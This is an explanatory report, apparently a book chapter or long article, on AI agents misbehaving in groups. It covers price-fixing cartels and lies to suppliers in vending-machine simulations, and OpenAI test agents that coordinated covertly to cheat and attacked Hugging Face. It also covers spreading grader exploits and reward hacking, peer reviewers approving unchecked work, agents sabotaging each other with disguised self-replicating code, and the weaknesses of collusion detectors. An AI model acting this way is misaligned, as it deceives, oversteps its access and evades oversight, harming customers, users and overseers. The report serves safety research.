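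*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) concludes from the same experiments that regulators may need to examine an agent's instructions, its written reasoning and how it reacts to past prices, as well as its code and the prices it sets. Instructions would be hard to regulate, however, because neither set that Fish and colleagues used looks suspicious.

### Cartels in a vending-machine contest

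The agents in these experiments could communicate only through prices. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, gave its own agents email. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's main test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them dishonest. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, and each tries to finish with the most cash. They can write to each other, trade goods and send money.

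The cartels attracted attention in February 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Futurism reported that in the solo test it turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro earned just under $5,500. In the Arena it organised a price-fixing cartel with all three competitors, including Gemini 3 Pro. According to a summary on the site Claude World, Opus 4.6 also lied to a supplier, saying it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them when it had ordered from others, and got a 40% discount. It also avoided paying refunds and later listed this among its successes.

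Opus 4.8, released in May, behaved better in most respects. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the lies or attempts to control competitors that the testers had seen in earlier Claude models. The model still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened price wars against agents that charged less than the agreed price. These written threats serve the same purpose as punishment in collusion theory.

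Claude Fable 5 reversed part of this improvement two weeks later. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal even in a simulation, but later considered offering a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Despite the cartels, Fable 5 finished behind both other models.

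In a larger set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so the result suggests but does not establish that Fable 5 is more prone to forming cartels. Andon Labs notes that Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. Each message from Fable 5 was also more than twice as likely to be about coordination.

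A contest in July 2026 shows why cartels are unstable. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, competed against Claude Opus 5 and against Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and once the others had agreed it charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). At the agreed price, three sellers who share the customers equally each earn about 22 cents per customer. A seller that attracts every customer at $2.14 earns 64 cents. The threshold for three equal sellers is 2/3, which Sol could have met only by caring about later sales. The contest also ends after a year, which weakens any threat of punishment as the end approaches.

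Sol finished with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the solo test, a figure that some trade reports, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), wrongly give as its contest result. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 also broke agreements with other agents and invented bids from suppliers. GPT-5.5 had refused every cartel, but its successor proposed one, so one version's good record is weak evidence of how the next will behave.

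### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents, then found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It left the training out for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives this as a reason the two models behaved differently, in a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

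Without it, Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and accepted prices roughly twice as high in negotiations, according to Andon Labs. The LessWrong review argues that a model needs to recognise dishonest tactics without using them, and that keeping it naive is not a lasting solution. Anthropic said it was working on training to improve the model's business skills while keeping it honest.

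The explanation fits the lying better than the price-fixing, because the quoted passage mentions dishonesty but not price-fixing, and Opus 4.8 continued to fix prices without the training. Opus 4.8 was also worse at business overall, so some of the decline in price-fixing may reflect lower ability. To separate these effects, Anthropic would have to train two models that differ only in whether they get the business exercises, and let both compete in the Arena.

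### Objections

The oldest objection to Calvano's experiment is that companies would have little reason to use Q-learning, because it needs long and expensive training before it prices well and competitors can easily exploit it. That objection was reasonable, but it applies much less to language models, which are already trained. Fish and colleagues cite reports that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI for pricing.

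A second doubt is whether high prices in these experiments amount to collusion at all. In some of GPT-4's runs, the price rose above the monopoly level, where both firms would have earned more by charging less. Sellers that had learned to exploit their customers wouldn't price that high, so part of the result may come from a general reluctance to lower prices. Fish and colleagues' definition still covers this case, because it counts any price above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. Customers pay too much either way, but the remedy may differ. A model that misjudges demand needs better data, which could help a colluding model collude more precisely.

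The markets are also artificial. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, two sellers compete for 300 periods, see each other's exact prices and never face a new competitor. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out much of real business. The Arena is more varied, but Andon Labs notes that the models often identify the setting as a simulation and cite this to justify their actions. The petrol stations provide the best evidence from a real market, although their pricing software wasn't a language model. Real markets also have buyers who notice high prices and competition authorities that can fine the sellers.

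The most specific objection is that real rivals differ from one another. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), one agent aimed for long-run profit and the other had instructions to maximise only its immediate profit. The patient agent settled at $1.65, well below the collusive benchmark of $1.80, because the other kept looking for chances to undercut it. The threshold implies this result, because each seller has to meet it separately and a seller that ignores the future has a δ of 0, so it cannot meet it.

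However, a market is better protected when some sellers are impatient than when sellers merely buy their models from different labs. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the pricing agents differed, and Calvano's algorithms colluded even when their costs were unequal. In the Arena, models from different companies joined the same cartels with the help of email. But few companies would tell their agents to ignore the future, so regulators can't count on finding an impatient seller in every market.

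In a 2020 article on competition policy, Calvano and colleagues called algorithmic collusion a real risk but said its seriousness was still hard to assess. Language models have since removed one of the main practical barriers to collusion, though nobody has yet shown that they raise prices in an actual market.

### Why economists led this work

Economists were already asking whether software could fix prices before language models were good enough to do it. They had a theory of what collusion looks like and a competitive price to compare results with. Competition authorities wanted an answer, and economists had data from a real market, German petrol stations.

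AI labs had less reason to look for collusion. A pricing agent that keeps prices high does what its user asked, and it harms customers it never deals with. Evaluations of a single model would also miss the problem. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it had done best at setting prices as a monopolist, but that test could not reveal collusion because it involved no competitors.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all helped to fund the study by Fish and colleagues. Anthropic also included a section on Andon Labs' tests in its system card for Opus 4.6, and later ran its own pricing game. But Fish and colleagues couldn't determine what in GPT-4's training had made it avoid price wars. Tracing a model's behaviour to particular training documents is an unsolved problem, and outside economists don't have the documents.

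## Rule-breaking that spreads among cooperating agents

Agents that fix prices harm outsiders while doing roughly what their principals asked. Agents can also work together against their principals' instructions. In the largest known case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing cooperated for days to cheat on the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

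### The attack on Hugging Face

Two accounts appeared in August. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which they examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI could remove confidential details.

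ExploitGym tests whether a model can attack a program through a particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, so some probably have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. Some noticed that they shared an internal software store with other agents and could leave messages there.

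One agent posted a request for help on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents soon divided up the work. One with a large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then handed out hundreds of assignments. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. They developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The conventions did not always work, as when one agent announced that it would go ahead unless somebody objected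 but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn something. Coordinators looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably end their attempts. One reluctant agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents benefiting from others' work without contributing. This willingness to sacrifice for the group would have kept the fish from running out in the fishing game.

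Much of the effort was also pointless. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce passing answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI used no such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped that data stored there would show how the scorer worked. More than a thousand agents shared their findings for days without discovering their mistake.

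Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board soon joined it. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, an assignment from another agent in 25, and a wish to help peers or the group in 21. Loyalty was therefore a much less common motive than the hope of cheating. One agent also used its peers as an excuse, recognising that the attack was outside its task but continuing because "task impossible, peers doing it".

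Ethical objections seldom changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email a real researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as manipulation. No agent alerted a human, and only three to six considered doing so.

The figures on motives are less certain than the counts of agents and messages. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They also could not question the research model.

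OpenAI traces the communication partly to training. It trains its models to delegate work to helpers through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised a channel during training, and the training reinforced this. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply. OpenAI also says it tested the models without its usual safeguards. By its preliminary measurements, the tendency to attack outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software used in its products.

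A similar case soon followed. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 472* that researchers had found 18,000 posts that agents had written on a German message board to communicate during a web-search task. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

### Cheating and protest among mathematics agents

Google DeepMind saw cheating spread among agents that it had told to collaborate. Six of its researchers described the case in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which appeared on 3 September 2026, according to The Indian Express. They asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could use a public board and direct messages, and the system added every accepted proof to a shared library. The first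 agent to submit an accepted proof of a conjecture claimed it permanently. The researchers forbade cheating and warned the agents that any attempt would be rejected.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agents honestly solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one found a flaw in the grader that let it pass without a real proof. The system published that agent's false proofs in the library, where other agents studied them and worked out the method. Within 27 minutes they had claimed all 34 remaining problems.

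Nine of the 100 agents dismissed the rules outright, and five refused to cheat at first but then joined in. Another 24 protested, and 62 never noticed the cheating. More than a third of the 38 that did notice (14) took part. One of the five that joined in later had seen others cheat without any penalty and concluded that the threat in its instructions was a bluff. The design also put pressure on honest agents, because they could no longer solve any problem a cheat had claimed.

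The protesting agents acted without being asked. One audited the library and told three others that its proofs were fraudulent. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board, filed a bug report and quit. Others organised a boycott, proposed repairs to the grader, or demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. At least one agent guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to test for cheating, so some of this good behaviour may have occurred because agents suspected they were being watched.

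DeepMind's researchers argue that closing legitimate channels only drives agents to hidden ones, so developers should provide open channels and monitor them. Drawing on Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources, they also propose graduated penalties and rules that the agents help make. The Hugging Face incident supports the warning about hidden channels, since OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents. The case for self-government is weaker, because the agents that objected to the cheating sent their complaints to an address that nobody read until the run was over, and they did not stop the cheats from claiming every remaining problem.

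A quarter of DeepMind's mathematics agents protested, while none of OpenAI's agents told a human. DeepMind's agents had somewhere to complain, whereas some of OpenAI's reasoned that they had no way to report the attack. OpenAI's agents had mostly found the board because they were already looking for a way round their tasks, so the agents on it were the ones least likely to object. The two groups also ran on different models, and neither case shows how much each of these differences mattered.

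### Why agents copy a cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran controlled experiments on how cheating spreads. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents and six frontier models.

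When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether it had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An accepted cheat might spread because it shows other agents that cheating is allowed or because it shows them how to cheat. Vaid found evidence for both. Among agents with no teammates, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one extra sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence. They had no example to copy, so the apparent permission was enough to increase cheating. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat and the record showed the rejections, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a rejected cheat. The rejected code showed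 them a method that passed the test.

Warnings reduced cheating if they came in time. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied a single cheat. Only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 did so after a second warning. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The protesters in DeepMind's run faced the same problem because the library held only proofs that the grader had accepted.

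Vaid also placed one agent that persistently cheated in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share that cheated grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When the networks moved on to another problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. In a separate experiment, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. The figure was 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes. Agents seem to keep cheating mainly while the example remains in the text they are working from.

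Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so these results don't show that one company's models resist cheating better.

### Agents that approve each other's work

One possible remedy for cheats that spread because a grader accepts them is to have agents check each other's work. Xinrui Shi and Diyi Yang of Stanford and Yanzhe Zhang of Georgia Tech tested this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), which the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita describes. Pairs of agents worked through series of ten tasks, such as testing Python code or querying a database. After each task they exchanged messages, and each agent accepted or rejected its partner's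 work. The pair earned a shared bonus for every correct verdict.

The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after checking the complete log of how it was done, and required the agent to reject the work otherwise. But an agent could send at most 1,000 characters per turn, and the logs averaged 5,289. The agents solved 85–94% of the tasks correctly, so an agent that always accepted would be right that often, while one that obeyed the rule and always rejected would be right only 6–15% of the time.

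Shi and colleagues tested ten models, from families including GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found collusion in 94% of the sequences. Gemini 3.7 Flash usually negotiated it openly. GPT-5.6 Luna tended to join in after its partner had broken the rule and earned the bonus. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 often began colluding without discussing it.

The 94% figure makes the behaviour sound more common than it was, because it counts any sequence of ten tasks with at least one lapse. If agents had broken the rule together in only 24% of rounds, independently each time, the figure would still be about 94% (1 − 0.76¹⁰). They actually did so in 66% of rounds, which is a better measure.

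It is debatable whether this behavior counts as collusion. The agents approved work they had not checked, against their instructions, and some of that work was wrong. They could not meet the condition for accepting work, but they could always have obeyed the rule by rejecting it. The behavior fits the broad definition of collusion because the designers wanted each agent to judge independently. But it may also have been a reasonable reading of two conflicting instructions, since the bonus rewarded accurate verdicts and accepting was usually accurate.

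The control experiments support conflicting interpretations. When the researchers rewarded agents simply for accepting, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. An agent that sought only points would have kept accepting, so this model seems to have broken the rule only when doing so could be justified as serving accuracy. But collusion also disappeared when the researchers erased the agents' memory between tasks. If blind approval were simply the sensible response to a badly written rule, agents should have given it even without a shared history.

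Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard in *Colosseum*. They look for a group that acts on a hidden goal of its own and measure how much this harms the original task. By that standard, what matters is how much faulty work the pairs accepted compared with honest checkers, and the 94% figure is weak evidence of that. It would also have helped to offer a third verdict, "unable to check". Agents could then have admitted the problem, and any that still accepted the work would have had a weaker excuse.

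The excuse is much weaker in *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026). The experiment offered agents secret tools for colluding in two games and described the tools as unfair and harmful to others. Agents still used the tools when they gave an advantage. One of the games, Liar's Bar, is about deceiving opponents, which may have made unfair play seem more acceptable.

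### Can safe agents make an unsafe group?

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist, draws four lessons from the incidents of the past year. He begins by claiming that safety often does not compose, meaning that a group of agents may lack a safety property that every member has. Anderson published the post on the same day as the report by Wijk and colleagues, and worked mainly from an earlier talk by OpenAI.

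One of his examples is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude divide an attack into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other instances of Claude. Claude's refusals and monitoring failed to stop them. The campaign is a real-world version of the experiment in which researchers split the writing of insecure code between two models, and people directed the agents in both cases.

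An agent is corrigible if it accepts human oversight and lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) starts from a known result that a single agent has a reason to defer when it is unsure what its principal wants, because the principal can stop it when it is about to make a mistake. The paper proves that individually corrigible agents can become incorrigible as a group once each takes the others' behaviour into account.

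A race with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. An agent can accept an offer that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −2 to its principal, and only the principal knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 on average. Asking first is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, because the principal will decline a bad offer, so a single agent asks.

Suppose two agents with different principals want the same offer, which is either good for both or bad for both. If one acts at once and the other stops to ask, the one that acts gets the offer. If both act at once or both stop to ask, each has an even chance of getting it.

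| | Agent B asks first | Agent B acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A asks first** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent A acts at once** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so neither agent asks, and both principals get a payoff of 2 instead of 2.5. Competition leads the agents to give up human oversight that each would have welcomed if it had no competitor.

The proof shows that, under certain conditions, agents that are each corrigible on their own can fail to be corrigible together. It does not show how often real systems meet those conditions. It also concerns agents that defer because they are uncertain about what people want. Current language models may defer for other reasons, such as habits from training, and these could be stronger or weaker when rivals are present.

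Of the experiments, Vaid's best supports the claim, because the same model with the same weights seldom cheated alone but nearly always did after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence. Anderson points out that agents probably found the message board only if they were already trying to cheat, and OpenAI's figures support this. Tasks that no model had solved were only 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. The agents were already behaving unsafely before they met, and the board made them more dangerous by letting them share discoveries that few could have made alone.

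A lab could look for some of these effects without running a large group, by showing a single model a made-up team record that contains an accepted cheat and seeing whether the model copies it. Anderson accepts that such a test might in principle bring out the behaviour, but argues that it can't show how a whole group would develop. The test might also underestimate how often agents copy cheats. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenter.

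### Correlated failures, ambition and tradeoffs

Anderson also argues that a model can be dangerous without secretly pursuing the same bad goal everywhere, as models do in many theories of AI danger. If a situation makes one instance misbehave, he says, other instances in that situation are likely to do the same. The cause could be a message from another agent or something in a shared environment, such as a code repository that thousands of agents read.

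The rush to join the Hugging Face attack fits this well. DeepMind's run fits less well, since agents built on the same model reacted to the same cheat in opposite ways, although they had different personas and had seen different messages. Vaid's results suggest the correlation is strong when every agent sees the same clear sign of approval and fades when that sign is gone. Anderson also mentions research by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which the spread of bad ideas between agents was easy to contain.

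He concludes that a monitor should be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from another family. That advice seems sound even if correlation is weaker than he fears. Wijk and colleagues, for example, had trouble when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read its own transcripts.

Anderson has the least evidence for his claim that rogue groups will tend towards more ambitious goals. He argues that agents with large goals need more help, so they recruit more. Ambitious ideas may also spread more readily within a group, and efforts to shut groups down may leave the most persistent ones. OpenAI's agents did look for help when they were stuck. Their methods became much more drastic, but Anderson acknowledges that their goal was still to pass a test.

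He also notes that OpenAI wiped the agents' original message board and that agents later rebuilt it. This is poor evidence of a persistent group, because the agents that rebuilt it belonged to a new set of runs. They started the new board two days after OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July. According to OpenAI, the new agents' model had been in training while agents were using an earlier board. The new agents probably rebuilt the board out of a habit learned in training, and developers would need to remove that habit there.

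Training against one failure may encourage another. Training agents to cooperate could make them collude, while training them to compete could make them exploitative and resistant to correction. OpenAI's account of its collaboration tool supports the concern about cooperation. Anderson adds that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI's models. He would be less worried if the cause were both labs' training with helper agents than if models had discovered that secret cooperation is useful in general. Nobody has published the comparison that would show which explanation is right.

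He cites Claude's conduct in the vending-machine contest as an example of the harm done by competitive training, and writes that this conduct disappeared once Anthropic dropped the training. However, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. He also warns that agents rewarded for their share of a group's work will exaggerate their contributions, but this is still only a prediction.

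DeepMind's run shows the tradeoff most clearly, because the library that spread the cheat also let other agents discover it. Without communication, the agent that found the grader's flaw could still have cheated, but the others could not have audited its proofs.

### Detecting collusion from inside the models

Agents might hide an agreement in messages that look like ordinary conversation to an overseer. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Aaron Rose and colleagues at Oxford looked for such agreements in the models' activations instead, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text.

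The method first learns a "direction", a set of weights that separates honest agents from colluding ones, from examples of both. It then records each agent's activations during a conversation and averages them into one list of numbers. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results to get the agent's score. Finally, it combines the scores of the whole group and reports collusion if the result exceeds a threshold.

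Averaging the agents' scores can hide differences between them. If four agents score 0.1, 0.2, 1.8 and 1.9, their average is 1, the same as if each had scored 1. But the gap between the two pairs suggests that two agents have an understanding the others don't share. One of the Oxford methods looks for subsets of agents whose scores differ from the rest in this way.

In one test of whether collusion can be detected, an agent playing blackjack counts cards and tells a teammate when to raise its bets, using a code they invented beforehand. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports results for open-weight models from four families. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding game gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best detection method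 for each model achieved between 0.99 and 1.00, although the researchers had trained it on a very different kind of interaction. When they told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour in the conversations, it marked every game as collusion, including the honest ones.

The method was less reliable in other situations, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock-market manipulation. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reproduced the perfect score on the benchmark's core scenarios. On unfamiliar scenarios, the best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.79–0.85. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of honest runs, it would catch 17–23% of colluding ones. The 1% figure is uncertain because each set of scenarios contained at most 36 honest runs, too few to measure a rate that low.

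Those figures would make the detector hard to use where collusion is rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs involved collusion, a detector that caught 20% of those 10 and flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 12 alarms, only two of them correct. It would miss the other eight cases. It might still help an investigator decide which runs to read first.

The method also requires access to the models' activations. A lab has these for its own models, and anyone can obtain them for models with published weights, but no single company would have them for a group of agents from several labs. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so hidden meaning was not the main difficulty. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's security staff had linked suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board in an earlier ExploitGym run, and had advised that there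 was no need to stop it.

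## Anthropic's 2026 experiments with groups of Claude agents

Anthropic studied groups of agents deliberately, whereas OpenAI learned how its agents behaved as a group from an attack that nobody had planned. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published on 13 August 2026, is probably the fullest account a frontier lab has given of testing its own models together. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities and behaviour in new models, did the work.

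The team used up to six versions of Claude in each experiment: Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were the oldest, and Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line. In June, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained.

### Three agents with contradictory orders

The main experiment resembles an earlier accident at Anthropic. The June system card for Mythos 5 describes agents that were meant to solve mathematics problems separately. A fault in the surrounding software sometimes started several of them in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many shut down the others' programs and tried to protect their own, for example by launching decoys. Some wrongly guessed that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and reacting to certain words, so they changed their vocabulary. Anthropic called this a "multiagent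 turf war" and had observed it only once.

In the August experiment, three copies of one model each had their own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the program they had to change ran on a fourth. One copy had orders to rewrite the program from Python into Rust, another into Go and the third into TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. They had no messaging channel, but they could leave notes in files and in the comments attached to each change. All three had administrator rights, so any of them could shut the others out.

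An agent that installed its own version soon found that another agent had replaced it. All the models quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage the others while protecting their own work. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and stopped a rival's processes. They also disguised hostile code as routine monitoring or as another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware.

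Anthropic ran 120 trials with each model, each lasting up to four hours. It counted a trial as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining trials never settled. The ranking of Sonnet 5 below comes from *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's commentary on LessWrong.

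| Model | How its 120 runs ended |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98%, in some cases after a lockout |
| Sonnet 5 | The second-highest share of truces |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours; some lockouts later turned into truces |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly force or no settlement, with dozens of runs still unsettled after four hours |

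The 98% figure, about 118 of 120 runs, describes only how the runs ended. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace, and Anthropic counts these runs as truces. On a company's real server, the lockout might already have interrupted a service or destroyed someone's work. A fuller measure would also record how much damage the agents did before they stopped.

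Some agents recognised that an action could cause harm while they were still considering it. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that revoking the others' access was very aggressive and might hurt "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would make the server unusable. That is a reasonable concern, but the agent could also have stopped and asked a person.

Many of the truces began when an agent worked out that the others had different orders and weren't hostile. The agents then removed their harmful code, explained the clash in a file and asked for a human to intervene. An Opus 4.8 agent that had hidden a program from its rivals wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." (A daemon is a program that runs in the background.)

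Mythos 5 agents also reached truces without involving the humans. In several runs, they agreed to write the program in all three languages, measure which version ran fastest and keep that one. The agent assigned to Rust expected Rust to win. It looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral, and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded politely and dropped their assignments.

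The contest resembles the lottery that can settle a dispute over something indivisible, because the losers have to accept the result. Ending the sabotage this way was better for everyone than four hours of it, but nobody had authorised the agents to choose the language. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a critique on the site yage.ai, points out that two of the three users lost what they had asked for in a deal they had no part in. A user might have wanted Go for reasons other than speed, such as having a team that knew no Rust. A truce protects users better when the agents stop work and ask them to decide than when the agents pick a winner, but both kinds count towards the 98%.

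### Copies that make the same choice

Three copies of one model had fought because their orders differed. Copies with the same orders caused other problems because they tended to do the same thing at the same time. When 30 agents started on a shared software project together, 18 created a branch, or separate working copy of the code, with the same name. In a writing workshop that left the subject open, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". More than half the agents in another group, when asked to make something impressive, built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can translate its own code. They could have told each other what they were doing, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

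An earlier project shows how this can waste work. According to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Opus 4.6 write a compiler over two weeks, at a cost of about $20,000. Anthropic reported that the agents worked well in parallel while there were many separate faults to fix, since each could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was a single large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

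The job-queue experiment went wrong for a similar reason to the fishing game, but the result was worse. Several agents had to get jobs through a system that could handle only a limited number of requests, and they had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. Each agent could gain by sending more requests, but together they used up the capacity they all needed. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

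Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but acknowledges that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and on how readily the model cooperates. A forum would be most useful where no one has the control over the whole system needed to set quotas, as when agents from many companies use the same public website.

The agents' similarity did not make them cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma either. They could talk, and they all settled on the same strategy, as some decision theorists expect near-copies to do. But that strategy led them all to defect at once, which sharply reduced their rewards.

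### Price-fixing with and without messages

Sellers that think alike can also find it easier to keep prices high. The team placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate. By the third, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

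This result extends earlier research on language models, in which Fish and colleagues mostly studied markets with two sellers. A high price is harder to maintain with more sellers. It would help to know how many of Anthropic's agents kept to the agreed minimum, since GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its partners in the vending-machine contest as soon as they had agreed.

When the team removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because Bertrand competition also leads sellers with identical costs to identical prices. Matching prices amount to collusion only if they stay above the competitive level, and Anthropic's account doesn't give the prices. It also doesn't report whether the agents punished a seller that cut its price. Such punishment was the strongest evidence of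 collusion in Calvano's experiments.

### Deciding whom to believe

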